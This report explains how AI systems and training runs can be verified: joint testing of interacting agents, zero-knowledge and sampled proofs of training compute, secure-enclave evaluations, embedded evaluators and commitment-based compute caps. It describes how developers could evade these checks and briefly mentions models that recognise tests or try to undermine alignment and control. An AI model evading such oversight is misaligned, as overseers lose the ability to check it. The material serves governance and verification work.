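### Safe alone, unsafe together

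Suppose that two data centres share a power line that can carry 100 units, and that each has an AI system controlling its load. Every hour, each system checks the other's last load and takes whatever capacity is left, up to 60 units. An auditor tests each system alone against a neighbour with a steady load, and the total never exceeds 100. Both developers could prove in zero knowledge that this holds for every steady load from 0 to 100. But if the two systems run together and each starts at 40, both take 60 the next hour, and the total reaches 120.

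| Hour | A's load | B's load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Each system detects 60 free units and takes them at the same time as the other. If they took turns instead, A would rise to 60, B would stay at 40, and the total would never exceed 100. The danger therefore depends on how the systems are connected and on how each behaves. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of language models, whose joint decisions could change dramatically when they responded in a different order.

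Approving systems one at a time can't, in general, block every unsafe pair while allowing every safe one. Franco and Gershenson construct two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, that can send each other numbers. Each agent is safe alone on every input, but a pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j. A list of approved agents that includes both α₁ and β₁ allows an unsafe pair. If the list leaves out β₁, it also blocks β₁ from working with α₂, which would be safe.

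The auditor therefore has to test the systems together. The simplest way to do this while keeping the weights secret is for each developer to commit to its model and run it on its own computers. The auditor then chooses a scenario, the models exchange messages, and each developer later proves that its committed model wrote its side of the conversation. If a scenario takes 100 messages, each short enough for FlashProve, the proofs would take about 16 minutes on one GPU, or about 260 GPU-hours for a thousand scenarios.

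In such a test, each developer sees how its rival's model responds, which may reveal something about the rival's objective. To hide the messages as well, the developers would have to run both models inside a secure multiparty computation, check the weights against the commitments there, and reveal only whether the limit held. This would be far slower, and no system described here has done it for large language models. Liang and colleagues leave even versions of zkLLMPoT in which several parties share one model or choose the questions together to future work. A secure enclave could run both models much faster, if both developers trusted it.

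The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An update to one system changes 511 of these groups. Auditors could test only the groups whose members interact, but those groups are hard to list in advance when AI agents find their own partners online.

If the joint limit is on something measurable, it may be easier to control the connection between the systems. For example, a device on the power line that lets only one data centre raise its load at a time would keep these two within the limit without anyone having to test the systems together or see inside them.

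## Proving how much computation a training run used

Policy proposals for limiting AI development most often choose training compute as the quantity to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two main reasons: frontier models need huge amounts of compute, roughly doubling every six months over the past decade, and computing on that scale is detectable. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that nobody can easily tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model for social benefit or for crime. A rule can instead refer to the size of the training run, whatever its purpose.

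### Counting operations

The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Each parameter then takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, because every matrix product on the way forward requires two more on the way back. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

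training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is almost four times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size would reach that threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

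A United States executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in 2025. The order relied on developers to report their own totals, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). To prove its total, a developer would have to show how large its model was, how much data went into each training step, and how many steps it ran, preferably without revealing the model's design.

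### Snapshots and partial re-running

Shavit's proposal is the starting point for most later work. It has four main parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip hashes the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory and stores the hash for inspectors.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints). It gives the inspectors only hashes of these.
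3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and demand a transcript that accounts for each hash they find.
4. The developer loads the transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and tests whether it ends up close to the second one.

The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Shavit calculates that a run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100 chips for a year. If a company owns 100,000 chips and each chip logs its weights about once every ten days, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching such a run within a month of its end. Checking for runs of this size worldwide might take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller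 runs are much harder to find. One the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would require about 24,000 inspections a year at the same company.

The transcript is the weak point because a developer could falsify it. The developer could claim that a logged set of weights was a random starting point and that no training had taken place. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. A developer could also commit to its data and settings before it knows which weights the chips will log.

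More elaborate forgeries remain possible. Researchers have found attacks on the original method of checking checkpoints, and a state might spend more on forging a transcript than on the training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. The trusted cluster is another difficulty because the developer must load its weights and data onto machines that its rival helped choose.

### The cost of proving every step

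A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would remove both problems, but it would have to cover every adjustment to the weights as well as every prediction. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports proving one update of a 10-million-parameter network in less than a second. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for a much simpler kind of model, a logistic regression trained on 4 GB of data.

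For larger models, researchers have so far produced proofs only for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of this training takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time.

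Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Baker and colleagues also expected such proofs to expose the model's architecture.

Floating-point arithmetic causes a separate problem. A company that sells a model's outputs can avoid it by serving an integer version of the model, but a proof of training has to cover the floating-point calculation the GPUs actually did.

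GPUs round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order they become ready, so two runs of the same training step can produce slightly different weights, and the hashes of those weights will then be completely different.

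### A design that proves a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer could avoid most of this cost by keeping a record it can't alter and proving randomly chosen parts of it. Nobody has built the system. On paper, it works like this:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes three secrets: a detailed description of the training procedure and architecture, the dataset, and the initial weights. It also publishes the most compute it will use.
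2. **First proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows from what it committed to.
3. **Hashes during the run.** At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer. Each step's hashes are chained to the previous ones, so the developer can't rewrite the history.
4. **Network record.** A device belonging to the auditor copies the traffic between servers and hashes it.
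5. **Challenges.** The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only when the record is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer must prove.

The network record is necessary because the developer produces all the other hashes itself. Without the record, the developer could train a large model while publishing a consistent set of hashes for a smaller one. A sampled number therefore has to appear both in the developer's hashes and in the traffic that the auditor's device recorded.

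To answer a challenge, the developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation on its GPUs, and feeds the results to a program that checks them inside a zero-knowledge proof. The program checks rounding much as whole-number proofs do, but it also checks the exponents. To multiply 5.2 × 10³ by 3.1 × 10¹ and keep two digits, for example, the proof shows that 52 × 31 = 1,612 rounds to 1,600 and that the exponents give 1.6 × 10⁵. The actual check is in binary and uses about 90 small equations for each multiplication and addition. For some other functions, a table of 65,536 rows covers every possible 16-bit input.

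The proof recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. A verifier can't check the whole product with one random combination here, because that shortcut adds the numbers in a different order and so gets different rounding.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from sampling. At the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 1,024 GPUs would take about 170 years to check every entry of one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model, but about seven hours to check only the sampled entries. This doesn't refute the old estimate for proving everything, and sampling gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor checks 1,000 random steps, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.004%. If only one step out of 100,000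 is false, the chance of missing it is 99%.

That is a tolerable weakness for a compute limit, since one extra step hardly changes the total. Each step's proof adds its operations to a running total and shows that the total is still under the published maximum. A developer who wants to understate its compute has to misstate something large:

| What the developer hides | What exposes it |
|---|---|
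| Wider layers | The committed initial weights don't have the declared shape |
| Extra layers | The last declared layer doesn't lead to the result the model really used, and the network carries more traffic |
| Twice as much data | Half the steps use data outside the committed set, so 7 random checks catch it 99% of the time |
| 10% more data | 49 random checks catch it 99% of the time |
| Extra steps | The network device counts more exchanges than the declared steps need |

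The first row assumes that the developer committed to the weights it used. If it committed to a smaller, fake model instead, the auditor would have to rely on the mismatch with the network traffic to detect this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their trust model depends heavily on the network record.

### Where the 2 to 10 percent comes from

The developer's estimated overhead is 2 to 10% of the cost of training, mostly from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192, so it would probably be higher for longer inputs. The rest of the overhead is an estimate for hashing.

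The 2 to 10% leaves out the proofs. For a run on the scale of Llama 3.1, with a budget of $100 million, the main costs would be:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of arithmetic | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on the small model |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Assumes better software; the present version would cost $1.6–3.3 million |
| Proofs for a mixed set of challenges | $326,000 | Calculated; includes only 10 complete steps |
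| Proofs aimed only at the compute total | $15,000–25,000 | Calculated |
| Proofs of 500 to 1,000 complete steps | $7–14 million | Calculated |

If the auditor wanted strong evidence about the whole procedure, the last row would apply, and the proofs could cost more than the changes to training. All the proving costs assume a speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

The 2 to 10% figure also applies to only one way of dividing the work among GPUs. Developers of very large models usually split individual layers across the GPUs in a server as well, which creates traffic between them. The existing settings that make this traffic repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that custom software could avoid the loss, or that the GPUs could do other work while they wait, but they haven't tested this on a full training run.

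The developer could easily store the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take up 81 TB, but storing them for a whole run of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. The auditor would therefore have to check each stretch of the run before the developer deletes its weights, or the developer would have to be able to recreate old steps exactly from checkpoints.

### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They don't break the estimate down by task, and they make it conditional on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems.

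The riskiest part is proving the backward half of a training step, which computes the adjustments to the model. Nobody has yet done this in the GPUs' own arithmetic for a complete language model, even one with a million parameters. If it turns out to be infeasible, the protocol would need a new design. Another problem is matching network traffic to the hashed results, because the Nvidia software that moves data between GPUs has no stable, published format. Hardware faults also complicate the evidence, because a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and even one looks just like tampering.

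The network device can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server, so someone could train a separate small model there unnoticed. Eight H100s working at full speed for a year would perform only about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the EU threshold.

More seriously, the design covers only the initial training of dense models in one data centre. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, and proofs of their training would also have to cover which experts the router chose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so the developer can't commit to the dataset beforehand. Instead, the developer could commit to the random seeds and later prove that the model produced those attempts. When training spans several data centres, different organisations may control the links between them, and the auditor needs a trusted record from each.

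Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding request from a co-author of the design, says the most likely failure is that no protocol will be both affordable and robust against attack. The request, since approved, was for about $8,000 a month for up to a year, so this part of the research is still very small.

### Would special chips be better?

A chip could instead record its own work and sign the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that rival states may not trust designs controlled by a few companies, and that new verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install. Baker and colleagues add that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120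 billion.

Chips have direct access to the code and data they process, while every outside method has to infer these from traffic, power use or samples, which leaves more room for error. Chips could also handle mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning without a new proof for each. Some of the necessary security features are already common, although *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current secure enclaves typically can't handle training the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

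The comparison of 36 months with six to ten years also unfairly favours the cryptographic design, because the first figure is an optimistic estimate for a prototype, while the second is a cautious estimate for finished hardware across whole data centres. The cryptographic design needs special hardware too, and nobody has built an open, verified device that can hash traffic at the required 400 gigabits per second. The interim substitute is a programmable network card that signs its own record, which again requires trusting a manufacturer.

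Still, a network recorder is much simpler than an AI chip, and the auditor can supply it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also relies on recorders added to existing data centres, with a target cost below 10% of the hardware they monitor. Auditors would re-run random samples of the recorded work on isolated machines, as in Shavit's proposal, with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" until they mature. Starting with re-runs seems more practical. A training run can't be recorded after it finishes, but the parties could start collecting hashes and traffic records soon and change how they check them later.

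### How well compute stands for danger

Even a perfect proof of compute would be only indirect evidence about safety. More compute generally produces more capable models, but Shavit notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's specific abilities from the compute used to train it. Developers can also use the same amount of compute to train models to do very different things.

The link also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute required halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years and 5 × 10²⁴ in three, so it would fall below a fixed threshold while being just as dangerous. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more developers and detect smaller runs. Baker and colleagues expect outside monitoring to work best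 in the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of hidden compute matters less.

The compute count also depends on the kind of model. For a mixture of experts, the usual formula includes only the parameters that each token passes through, so Llama 4 Maverick's count would be about one twenty-fourth that of a dense model of the same size trained on the same data. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's total wouldn't include the compute used to train the large one.

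Measuring a training run's computation increasingly requires counting work done after the initial training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that initial training is still the largest single use of compute, but that reinforcement learning is increasingly important for the abilities of frontier models. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then trains on the best 1 trillion. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ in total, while training takes about six, or 6 × 10²³ in total. A rule that counted only the training would therefore leave out more than three-quarters of the computation. If the rule also counted generation, auditors would have to distinguish it from answering customers, which uses the same kind of computation.

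Cankaya doubts that a compute total would be enough for a serious agreement and wants records detailed enough to identify each piece of work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design could support some other claims, such as that a run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter flagged less than a certain share of the data. For now, a compute limit is probably most useful for deciding which models need closer testing. Auditors would not have to test every harmless model, though they could miss a small one that is dangerous.

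## Testing a confidential model in a secure enclave

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a developer's weights from the tester during a test, but it can't hide the tester's questions from the developer. A secure enclave can hide both if the developer and the tester trust the chip.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of NVIDIA H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

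### From locked machine to agreed result

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets each side publish a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher writes the test program using the mocks. The test then goes through six steps:

1. **Approval.** Both sides read the program and the rules on what it may take in, what it may give out and when it may run. They sign it if they agree.
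2. **Measured boot.** The enclave starts up. Each layer of software, from the firmware to the test program, hashes the next layer before starting it.
3. **Attestation.** The chip signs the hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of the software it approved.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, each side sends its secret in encrypted form, with a key that only this enclave can use.
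5. **Computation.** The enclave decrypts the model and the questions in protected memory and runs the test.
6. **Approved output.** The enclave sends the result to whoever the rules name, then shuts down and erases the rest.

If someone alters the operating system to copy the questions to a disk outside the enclave, the layer below hashes the altered version before starting it. The signed report then contains an unfamiliar hash, and neither side sends anything.

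A cheat might instead forward a genuine report from a different machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences. Each side sends the enclave a new random number that must appear in the report, so an old report can't be reused. The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The two sides encrypt what they send with that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt it.

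A matching hash shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. Somebody has to read the source code, compile it, and check that the result has the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file.

In the 2024 trial, Anthropic held the model and the AISI held the questions, though neither was really secret. GPT-2, a public language model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the AISI's tests. The trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, using the H100 and an AMD processor with its own enclave, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. Only the researcher who started the test received the result. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could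 read the AISI's evaluation code but not its dataset.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported two main security gaps. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but wouldn't be for a commercial model. A large model would also need a cluster of enclaves, where the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model. Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

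### A test with real secrets

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed the central milestone because neither organisation trusted the enclave with anything confidential. In August 2026, however, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a Google model whose weights are secret.

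| | 2024 trial | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Unused prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark; private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Tester | UK AISI | AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Enclave | H100 with an AMD processor | H100 with an Intel processor |
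| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

The developer's code for running the model and the tester's code for scoring the answers may themselves be trade secrets, so even with mocks, neither side can read everything before approving it. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive lines and let software check that those lines call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data out. The tester then knows that the developer's hidden code can't transmit the test questions, without knowing what the code calculates.

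The output's size still needs a limit, because hidden scoring code could disguise part of the model as a result. A score from 0 to 1,000 can carry at most about 10 bits, while a language model's weights take up billions of bits. A full set of written answers could carry much more than a score. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, so the weights' safety depended on the rest of the set-up.

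Google's code used some proprietary functions that the engineers found too difficult to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system exactly, because Google's private signing keys go into each build.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system, and signed and checked the attestation. This arrangement still protects well against accidents. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models, which can happen without a company intending it. But if AVERI had suspected Google of deliberate cheating, it would have had to rely on Google for much of the evidence.

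### Five percent or five times

Both OpenMined papers put the overhead of an H100 enclave below 5%, but neither team measured it. The 2026 paper takes the figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. *Attestable Audits*, discussed below, suggests that the overhead of a production-ready GPU version of its system might be as little as fivefold. That figure is far more pessimistic, but it is also only an estimate. A careful measurement on a large model would be more useful than either figure.

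Even by the pessimistic estimate, an enclave uses less GPU time than a cryptographic proof. FlashProve takes about 2.6 GPU-hours to prove a million tokens of questions and answers. Processing the same text without protection takes a little over two minutes of GPU time. A 5% overhead would add about seven seconds, and a fivefold slowdown would bring the total to 11 minutes. The enclave can also run the model in its normal number format, which FlashProve can't.

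Memory is a tighter limit. An H100 has 80 GB, enough for fewer than 80 billion parameters at one byte each. Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion parameters would take 200 GB even at half a byte each, so the model would need at least three H100s. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters next.

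### Audits that users can check

The best measurements come from a slower system built at the University of Cambridge and described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). It covers a model's later use as well as its test. During the test, an enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, a second enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and signs the reply. A different model swapped in after the test would fail this check.

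The test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves didn't support GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs.

| | Four cores, enclave | Four cores, no enclave | L40S GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
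| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10% but more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the delay came from running without a GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU; the paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with unprotected cores. A test with 1,000 answers of 300 tokens would take 45 hours and cost $17 in the enclave, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the GPU. For a safety test that a company runs once per model, $17 is negligible, though 45 hours could be inconvenient.

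Another weakness is that Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave, while the GPU ran it at 16 bits. The compressed version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, although the GPU version also had more room for text. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, and they suggest that a developer could test the compressed model and sell the full one. The two produced toxic replies at similar rates here, but that doesn't guarantee they would behave alike on every dangerous request, so it would be wiser to check a safety limit on the version in use.

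They also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that users can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave, each with an independent 10% chance that someone has secretly broken it. There is then only a 0.1% chance that all three could give false results, but a 27% chance that at least one leaks the model or the questions.

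### Weights that leave the developer's computers

A developer may want its model to run on a tester's or customer's machine. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The weights travel encrypted, and a program called a key broker holds the key. To get the key, the machine must request a single-use challenge and return attestations from its processor and, where required, its GPU (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate, and that the software meets the developer's conditions. It then encrypts the key so that only the running program it checked can use it. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

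OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public version's demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The public version's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

Even with better testing, the standard also couldn't distinguish a signature made by the chip from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. If the broker sends such an attacker the key to the weights, the attacker can keep a copy of the decrypted weights after access is withdrawn.

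### What the chip has to guarantee

All these systems depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip, and on certificates it signs to vouch for the matching public keys. Anyone who obtained a chip's secrets or the manufacturer's certificate-signing keys could forge a report that passes every check. States also face the risk that a government might be able to force a manufacturer in its own country to hand over keys.

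The lowest layers of firmware are closed source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those too. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that reports include the firmware's version, so a verifier can refuse old versions with known flaws. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator of a machine can't use it to target one victim. That is less reassuring for a state that suspects the manufacturer's government than for a company renting cloud computers, because a flaw in every chip would also be in the chips that state relies on.

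Even if no one can read the protected data directly, a computation can leak clues about it through side channels, such as how long a step takes or how much power it uses. Manufacturers and programmers can block the side channels they know about, but a verifier can't be sure that no others exist.

Physical access is the most serious weakness. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone who can tamper with a server can defeat the protections of current enclaves. Intel and AMD generally say their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. That is reasonable for their usual customers, who mainly fear hackers and careless administrators, and whose cloud company would lose its business if customers caught it tampering with servers.

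### When the suspect owns the machine

In an inspection, unlike in the usual situation, the owner of the machine has a reason to cheat. It can also work on the hardware unobserved for as long as it likes. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantees. Given the 2025 results, this is too optimistic if the owner is willing to tamper with its own servers.

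Whoever hosts the test has the best chance to attack it:

| Host | What the host could gain by breaking the enclave |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read the questions, or forge a pass |
| Tester | Copy the weights, or forge a failure |
| Third party | Any of these, on its own account or for one of the others |

A developer has more to lose than a tester, because a tester can write new questions if the old ones leak, but a developer can't take back stolen weights. Developers will therefore usually insist on being the host. The tester's main worry is then a forged result, since a developer that extracted the key could sign a report of a perfect score without running the test. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because it remains sound even if the prover controls every chip.

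A leaked key also casts doubt on older results, since anyone who has it can sign a false report and backdate it. The public log in the Cambridge design helps, because a report logged before the leak can't have been forged afterward.

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. It recommends enclosures that prevent or record tampering, and outside measurements such as power use. Cankaya's design for rivals also never relies on hardware keys or seals alone, and it does not need chips that both sides trust.

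Such precautions may be easiest to apply to testing, and would be much harder to apply to a whole data centre. A test needs only a few machines for a few hours, so the parties could buy them at random from ordinary shops, seal them in a room that both sides guard, and destroy them afterwards.

### Inspectors who work inside the company

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators internal access instead of relying on enclaves. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or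 competitors. The evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower, and each group works within an agreed scope.

| Evaluator | Time | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Broad internal access | Its findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
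| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, from training to internal use | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | An independent assessment |

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

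These evaluators can learn things that an enclave test would not show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. An enclave could keep the test questions secret and protect the score from tampering without revealing either kind of problem. It also can't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

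The public gets much less information. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This is more honest than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusions.

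Critics doubt that the evaluators have enough independence or access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can end their access at any time. NPR (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that many safety researchers think OpenAI's scheme falls far short of the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the scheme breaks this promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

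Developers can also withdraw access that depends on their goodwill. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had taken part in the 2024 enclave trial under its earlier name.

A company might accept METR's findings about a rival if METR had equal access to both. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing to a shared inspector. It would also know both companies' secrets, so each would have to trust it not to leak them, and its evaluators would need rules on what information they could take from one company to the other.

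Verification is harder between rival states. China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit's report about an American company, especially with the best evidence redacted, and no American company would give Chinese inspectors the access an employee has. Foreign inspectors could instead guard the sealed test machine, supply the secret questions, and check that the tested model's hash matches that of the model in use, without reading internal documents or talking to researchers. They would learn less than METR does, but their own government would have chosen them.

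## A shared compute limit between rival states or companies

In the running example, developers A, B and C use 30, 45 and 20 units of compute under a joint cap of 100. Secure aggregation can add up these figures, but the recipient learns that the total is 95. With additive commitments, the developers can prove that they are within the cap without revealing the total. Rivals also need evidence that the three figures are true and that nobody has left out a data centre. Most current proposals for AI agreements focus on getting that evidence.

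### Proving that a hidden total is under the cap

A Pedersen commitment uses two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how to write h as a power of g. To commit to x, a developer picks a random number r and publishes gˣhʳ. Multiplying commitments adds up the numbers inside them:

g³⁰hᵃ × g⁴⁵hᵇ × g²⁰hᶜ = g⁹⁵hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ

Here a, b and c are the developers' random numbers. The proof has four steps:

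1. Each developer publishes its commitment, with a zero-knowledge proof that the figure inside is between 0 and 127. Otherwise B could enter −20 and pull the total down.
2. Anyone multiplies the three commitments to get a commitment to 95.
3. Anyone divides g¹⁰⁰ by the result to get a commitment to 100 − 95 = 5.
4. The developers jointly prove that this last commitment also contains a number between 0 and 127.

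Only step 4 requires the developers to cooperate. The proof requires the number 5 and the sum a + b + c, and no developer knows either. But each developer holds a part of both, so together they can run a secure multiparty computation that finds the seven binary digits of 5 (0000101) without revealing them to anyone. The computation produces a commitment to each digit and a proof that each one is 0 or 1. Anyone can then check that the committed digits combine to the number committed to in step 3.

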